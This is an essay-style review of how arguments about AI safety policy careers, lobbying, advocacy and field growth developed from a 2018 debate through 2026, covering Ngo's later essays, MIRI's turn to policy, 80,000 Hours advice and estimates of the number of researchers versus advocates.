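One reader of the 2018 post estimated the cost of lobbying. About 12,000 lobbyists were active in Washington in 2011, and organised interests spent roughly $3.5 billion a year, so one per cent of that activity would take 120 lobbyists and $35 million a year. The reader thought this was far more than AI policy advocates could use at the time, and that it would be a mistake to spend it before they knew which policies would help.

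The reader also cited a study by Strategas, an investment-research firm, in which companies that lobbied heavily did very well on the stock market. Someone who thought they had read the study as a Strategas client remembered it as extremely poor. It covered only a few years, and the analysts could have tried many comparisons until one looked good. Even a sound study of this kind would be of little use to safety groups, because successful companies can afford more lobbyists, and a company seeking a tax break may face much weaker opposition than a group seeking to regulate an industry.

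By 2026 the sum no longer looked large. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Over a two-year election cycle, this one industry-side group would have about $38–70 million a year, or one to two times the reader's estimate. The comparison is rough because prices have risen and campaign advertising buys something different from lobbying.

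Safety groups have money too, but spending it hasn't achieved much. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes a New York Democratic primary in which Public First, a pro-safety network, backed Alex Bores and Leading the Future tried to defeat him. Leicht puts the money behind Bores at $19 million, more than half the reader's annual figure for lobbying the whole federal government. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had been the favourite from the start. One race can't show that the money was useless. But a rival can spoil a conspicuous campaign for much less than the campaign cost, and Leicht also thinks the fight frightened other politicians away from AI.

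Safety advocates also disagree about what to ask for. Ngo admitted in 2018 that the movement didn't know which interventions to push for, and in 2026 it was divided over a draft bill of nearly 300 pages published by Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte. The bill would have turned the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and given CAISI more money. In return, it would have overridden many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it because they expected to get a better deal later, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the draft but doubted that it would ever have passed.

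### With or without the public

ControlAI, a British campaign group, has tried the simpler method of emailing legislators and explaining the risk of extinction to them. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reported that the group had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in little over a year and that 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. Alfour designed the plan, and the figures are the group's own. They suggest that many politicians will listen to a direct account of extreme risks, although policy experts had warned Alfour that they wouldn't. But lawmakers who accept a briefing are probably more sympathetic than the rest, and signing a statement is much easier than voting for a law that an industry opposes.

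Others now argue that Ngo was wrong to think the movement could do without mass support. In *Transformer*'s article on "normies", the organiser Alex McCoy warns that Congress will respond to whichever groups turn up, and that safety advocates who avoid ordinary politics will be left out. He wants them to join people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Ngo himself had criticised the field for relying too much on fundraising and back-room deals, in a survey of experts about two years earlier.

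Leicht objects that such a coalition might drop extinction from its demands. A 2025 survey gives him some support, finding that existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. McCoy's side can cite the same result, since people focused on the lowest-ranked worry need allies.

The June order shows that public opinion alone isn't enough. The CSIS commentary noted that Americans overwhelmingly wanted federal regulation, yet a few executives delayed and softened a voluntary measure. An organised public might have made that harder. So far the movement has provided little test of this. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In October, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) used *AISN #83* to announce Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

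### Proposals to the companies

Ngo also expected several major AI labs to act on suggestions for coordinating on safety, if anyone had any. A commenter agreed that such advice could have a very large effect.

Testing before release is the clearest success. Anthropic and OpenAI have let government testers examine their models since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements. The companies have continued, but the government has apparently weakened its side by removing documents about the agreements and blocking publication of results. Nobody had agreed in advance which findings should stop a release either, so the US government forced Fable 5's withdrawal days after launch, even though US and British government testers had already examined its safeguards.

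Coordination to slow the companies down has been harder to achieve. The protesters in March asked company heads to promise to pause if all the others did. In July, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. They appealed to the government because competition discourages any one company from slowing down. In 2018, Ngo thought the labs lacked proposals. By 2026 they had some, but no company could safely act on them alone.

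The September accord asks less of them, and even so Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event without signing.

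## How did views on policy careers change after 2018?

After the debate, Ngo spent several years at DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies he had hoped to influence. He moved to OpenAI in 2021 and later left to work independently. Over those years he grew more doubtful about gaining power as a way to reduce existential risk. Meanwhile, some people who shared Pace's pessimism about a technical solution moved into policy for that reason.

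### Ngo's advice in 2023

In 2023, while at OpenAI, Ngo wrote down the career advice he gave most often. He told readers to find a "big lever" on the world, and thought AI safety was the biggest. Within AI safety, he advised choosing mainly by personal fit, because he thought being great at a job rather than mediocre mattered more than which job it was. This resembles his 2018 case for people who work best within a system. But he also praised a friend who had held four jobs that didn't exist until she proposed them, which is closer to Pace's advice.

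Ngo advised people entering governance research to become expert in one topic, such as tamper-evident logs on AI chips or gaps in export controls. He listed about two dozen topics that lacked a world expert, and thought a newcomer could advance one of them within six months. He thought starting with general strategy was a bad plan.

He also thought people overrated analysis and underrated proposals. A very successful forecasting model might raise his confidence in a claim from 25% to 75%, a factor of three, while one plan might be ten or a hundred times better than another. The comparison is loose, since you need some analysis to tell which plan is better.

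Ngo thought early proposals didn't have to be politically realistic. He expected new possibilities to open up and wanted concrete plans ready when they did. He had made a similar argument about crises in 2018, but he no longer wrote as if there were decades to prepare. He recommended short master's degrees and policy fellowships as quick routes to mid-career posts, and said little else about government jobs, which he called outside his expertise.

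### Power and backlash

A year later, in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Ngo warned about the pursuit of influence itself. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its actions tend to increase its power whatever its members' motives. The community raised a lot of money, sought influence in governments and companies, and favoured people worried about AI for jobs and grants. Outsiders can't easily check motives, so they judge a plan partly by who would gain power from it. Ngo saw signs of a backlash in conspiratorial news stories, attacks on billionaire philanthropy and the rise of a movement for open-source AI. He expected the struggle for control over AI to get harder as that control became more valuable and people very good at winning such struggles joined in.

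In 2018 Ngo named political influence as one of the things the movement most lacked. He later wanted advocates to work on legitimacy, for example by informing the public and designing safeguards against concentrated power. He also thought decision-makers' competence mattered more than whether they were already worried about AI, because the risks would become more obvious as AI improved. This weakens one reason for a policy career, since replacing a capable official with someone already worried about AI achieves less if the official would come to see the danger anyway.

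A reader later argued that Ngo had underestimated polarisation. The reader thought that any prominent issue in American politics will divide the parties unless the electoral system changes, so advocates must choose between getting attention and keeping support from both parties, even if they behave more modestly.

Ngo turned to the danger of doing harm in a talk in Boston shortly before the 2024 US election, and published the transcript in 2025. He divided the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves. People first worked out the ideas, then built organisations, and were now acting on a scale that affected whole countries. He thought hits-based giving, which Pace had admired, suited the second wave because a failed start-up usually just closes. It no longer worked in the third, in his view, because an attempt to shape AI regulation can do enormous harm as well as good.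 He accused environmentalists of causing climate change by blocking nuclear power. He thought restrictions on open-source AI might similarly hold back research into how models work, and central control over AI might make a takeover easier.

In other parts of the talk, he moved closer to Pace's view. He said technology had hugely increased what exceptional people can achieve, and that bureaucracy was "eating the world". In 2018 he had accepted that success was becoming more unequal but played down the implications. He now thought these two trends explained a split over AI. People who fear that small groups will misuse it want central control, while people who fear tyranny want power spread out. He hoped for checks and balances that both groups could trust, as in a constitution.

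Ngo attributed America's faster economic growth to Europe's regulation, but a commenter showed that population growth explained nearly all of the gap. Since 2000, the US economy had grown by about 55% and the EU's by 35%, while their populations had grown by about 20% and 5%. Output per person had therefore risen by about 29% in both. Someone who relies on theories this broad to influence a government could easily push it in the wrong direction, which was the danger Ngo was warning about.

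### The trouble with levers

By August 2026 Ngo distrusted the search for ways to have a large influence. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argued that researchers who had joined OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to make AI safe had done much to speed up its development. For example, they developed the method of training language models on human ratings of their answers, which helped make ChatGPT successful.

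Ngo thought these researchers had rationalised their work. People can nearly always imagine a future in which their work helps, and they tend to dwell on that future if they want to do the work. One such argument concerned "overhangs", stocks of unused potential, such as spare chips or untried ideas, that developers might suddenly exploit. Researchers said that using up an overhang early would make later progress slower and safer. But Ngo observed that people applied this argument to whatever they wanted to speed up and assumed that something else would hold progress back, which nothing would if everyone reasoned this way.

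He thought many people in the field, himself included, badly wanted a kind of influence that felt important, and that such influence tends to come with money, prestige and access to power. Those attractions were a large part of why he had joined OpenAI, and he realized he had once downvoted a critical post for fear of alienating the company.

Ngo applied the same suspicion to government jobs. Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two leading safety researchers, had left AI companies to work in government, and he gave them some credit but "not a huge amount", because they had moved from one kind of power to another. That seems harsh, since his main complaint about the companies was that safety work there also produced stronger AI, and a government tester doesn't have to build any. Irving had given much the same reason for leaving. He thought the benefits of safety work at a company often outweighed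 the downside of faster progress, but he was uneasy living with that tradeoff.

Ngo didn't object to people who care about safety holding power if they were honest about seeking it and had enough integrity to hold it. He asked them to choose as if they were choosing for many others too, to state the cruxes behind complicated decisions, and to say publicly when those cruxes fail or change. Someone joining a ministry might write, for instance, that they will leave if, after five years, they have had no say in any decision about advanced AI, and friends could then hold them to it.

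The essay is about AI companies and doesn't revisit the debate with Pace. Ngo also said he wasn't confident that speeding up AI had been bad for the world. A reader of an earlier essay in the series had suggested a simpler explanation, that making AI more capable was much easier than making it safe. If so, even a completely sincere community might have had the same effect.

Another reader replied that Ngo had correctly identified political naivety but was naive himself. The reader argued that even a flawed regulator has some effect on companies, which better norms among researchers don't restrain. This reader wanted the field to split into intellectual, political and financial arms, so that researchers could keep their standards while others promoted their ideas to legislators, executives and insurers. The researchers would have authority over the other two arms, but the reader didn't explain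 why those arms would obey when they had the money and the access to decision-makers.

A researcher at ACS, a small research group, doubted that many people could meet Ngo's standards. In early 2023 the group had thought of several ways to get more out of language models but published none of them. It got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Ngo had praised Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned the public about the company, but Kokotajlo got attention partly because he had worked there. A more far-sighted person who had refused to join would have gone unnoticed.

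The researcher thought the beliefs of people in this position drift until the rewarding choice seems harmless, and that they rarely decide to do harm for money. Pace had feared something similar would happen to people rising through government. Ngo answered that he mainly wanted to influence a few potential leaders, whose example would make it easier for others. Most people would still be subject to the drift the researcher described, and what employers and funders reward may matter more for them.

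### MIRI's turn to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started from a belief like Pace's but reached the opposite conclusion. It had worked on technical safety for most of its history, but Nate Soares, who worked there, wrote in 2020 that its latest research push had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) announced in its *Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communication would probably take priority over research from then on. Its leaders thought it very unlikely that anyone would learn to control AI smarter than humans in time to prevent extinction.

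MIRI wanted governments to stop companies from building such AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the group had become more hopeful, relatively speaking, about international agreements to halt development for a very long time. If governments weren't ready for that, they could at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. In terms of the T × I model, MIRI gave up on raising T quickly and tried to lower B, the chance that someone builds the AI.

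A second change made this seem possible. After the release of ChatGPT, the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. Such interest is much easier to get than a treaty. MIRI itself thought its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but still more likely to succeed than any other plan it knew of.

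MIRI also didn't share the long timelines on which Ngo's 2018 case depended. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was nine years until AI with general human-level ability. MIRI planned to speak to the public and work out what an agreement should contain, rather than ask graduates to spend those years working their way up in a ministry. In November 2025, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an example agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research. By mid-2026 the team had six more papers accepted for a workshop on AI governance, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026).

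A MIRI staff member dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She thought MIRI's greater strength in the longer run was research, and over the next one to three years she expected more from persuading AI companies and scientific advisers than from regulation. A commenter questioned the update's pessimism about technical research, arguing that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever developed an original approach to the problem, so their failure was weak evidence that it was hopeless. The commenter added that scientific breakthroughs often look impossible until they happen. Someone replying for MIRI agreed that this was a crux and said they would be much less keen on government intervention if they didn't expect a technical solution to come too late.

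### What career advisers recommend now

80,000 Hours has moved towards government work too, though it is more cautious than Ngo was in 2018. After ChatGPT appeared, its *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* still reported a lot of uncertainty about which strategies were best, though some ideas were beginning to win agreement. Its later review, *AI policy in the US government*, recommends government jobs to people who suit them. It describes putting policies into practice as often a bigger bottleneck than thinking of them, because someone has to get the details right, write rules that hold up and negotiate between agencies.

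The review cites the opioid crisis as a warning. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but they mainly addressed prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl was driving a rise in deaths that continued through 2022. A popular AI law could likewise address a danger that is no longer the main one.

Some of 80,000 Hours' advice partly agrees with Pace. It generally doesn't recommend starting in a low-level civil service job, because reaching a senior post usually takes too long. It prefers congressional offices, political appointments and fellowships, or entering the civil service later with experience from elsewhere. Many of these jobs are tied to one party, so a past donation can disqualify an applicant. 80,000 Hours also considers government work more likely to do accidental harm than most other governance careers, because officials find it hard to reverse a bad policy. It still recommends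 the policy master's degrees that Pace dismissed, because employers often require or prefer them for senior roles.

80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* gives less confident advice on research than Brundage did in 2017. Several experts warn in it that much research on AI governance may turn out to be useless, and that it is hard to tell even afterwards whether it was useful. The review also defends starting early, citing the work on export controls that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology began in 2019.

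### Too many researchers?

In 2025 an advocate from a small Washington group published a series of posts on LessWrong arguing that the field had its priorities backwards. The advocate used staff pages and LinkedIn profiles to count 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. The count excluded the ten people in the advocate's own group, which most of the field's large funders had declined to fund. If all ten were advocates, the ratio would be about 3.1.

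The argument rested on a comparison with builders. A surveyor is very useful to a thousand carpenters but nearly useless to one, because surveying only helps through the houses that carpenters build. Suppose there are A advocates and R researchers, and each advocate's effect grows with the amount of research according to a power b:

total effect = A × R^b

Moving one person from research to advocacy raises the total by a fraction of about 1/A and lowers it by a fraction of about b/R. These effects balance when R/A = b, so the best ratio of researchers to advocates is b. A ratio of 3.6 would be right only if 10% more research made every advocate about 41% more effective, which is hard to believe. If b were 0.5, there should be two advocates for each researcher, and rearranging the same 258 people that way would double the total.

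But the formula leaves out earlier research that advocates can still use, and research that officials read without an advocate's help. It also assumes that every policy worth advocating does good. The advocate listed eleven promising ideas that nobody had turned into usable documents, including a 2020 scheme for AI companies to share enormous profits with the public. Another was to make it easier for foreign AI researchers to move to America, so that a larger lead over China would leave more time for safety. In his 2026 essay, Ngo mentions work on visas for AI researchers as a case of safety advocates removing yet another limit on AI progress. If he is right, more advocates for that idea would make things worse.

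The advocate's best evidence for a change is what people learn by drafting laws. One group writing a model law had to choose a department to run a new AI office. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told the group they didn't want to enforce safety rules, so it decided that the Commerce Department needed a separate office. The advocate thought nobody would have found this in the academic literature. Ngo's 2023 preference for proposals over analysis is further evidence, and both suggest that a researcher can become more useful without changing jobs.

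### A larger field

AI policy was a very small field when these arguments began, and it has grown a lot, although the counts are rough. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated that about 400 people (plausibly 200 to 1,000) worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI, about 100 of them in strategy, governance or advocacy. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the non-technical side grew from 100 people in 2022 to 500 in 2025, while the technical side grew from 300 to 600.

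A fivefold increase in three years would mean growth of about 71% a year, but McAleese's own model of the non-technical field gives about 30%. At 30%, 500 people in 2025 would imply about 230 in 2022, so much of the apparent growth may come from a longer list of organisations. However, the model also understates growth, because it counts each organisation's present staff from the day it opened and so makes past totals too large. The true increase is probably between twofold and fivefold. The 2025 figure also depends on whom you count, since it includes 50 people at the European AI Office, who have many duties besides preventing extinction.

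McAleese's list partly supports the complaint about research. It includes 161 people in organisations labelled as research, about twice the 79 in those labelled as advocacy. Another 223 work in organisations labelled as governance, a mix of research institutes, company teams and public agencies.

Opinion among the field's leaders has shifted towards policy. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees which areas most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy were among the most popular answers, while technical safety research came tenth out of fourteen, chosen by only 15% of the 58 respondents. The question was about extra resources, so someone could value technical work highly and still think it had enough. A critic also guessed that the circle the organisers invited from represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject.

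Newcomers have many more ways into AI policy than they did in 2018. GovAI, a research nonprofit, had a record 74 people on its three-month fellowships in 2025. A review of hiring in the spring of 2026 found 15 to 20 fellowships for policy and governance, with a rough guess that several hundred people complete them each year. A junior applicant is therefore easier to replace than before. The same review found that employers still lacked experienced political operators and people who understand both policy and the technology, though its evidence on policy was uncertain.
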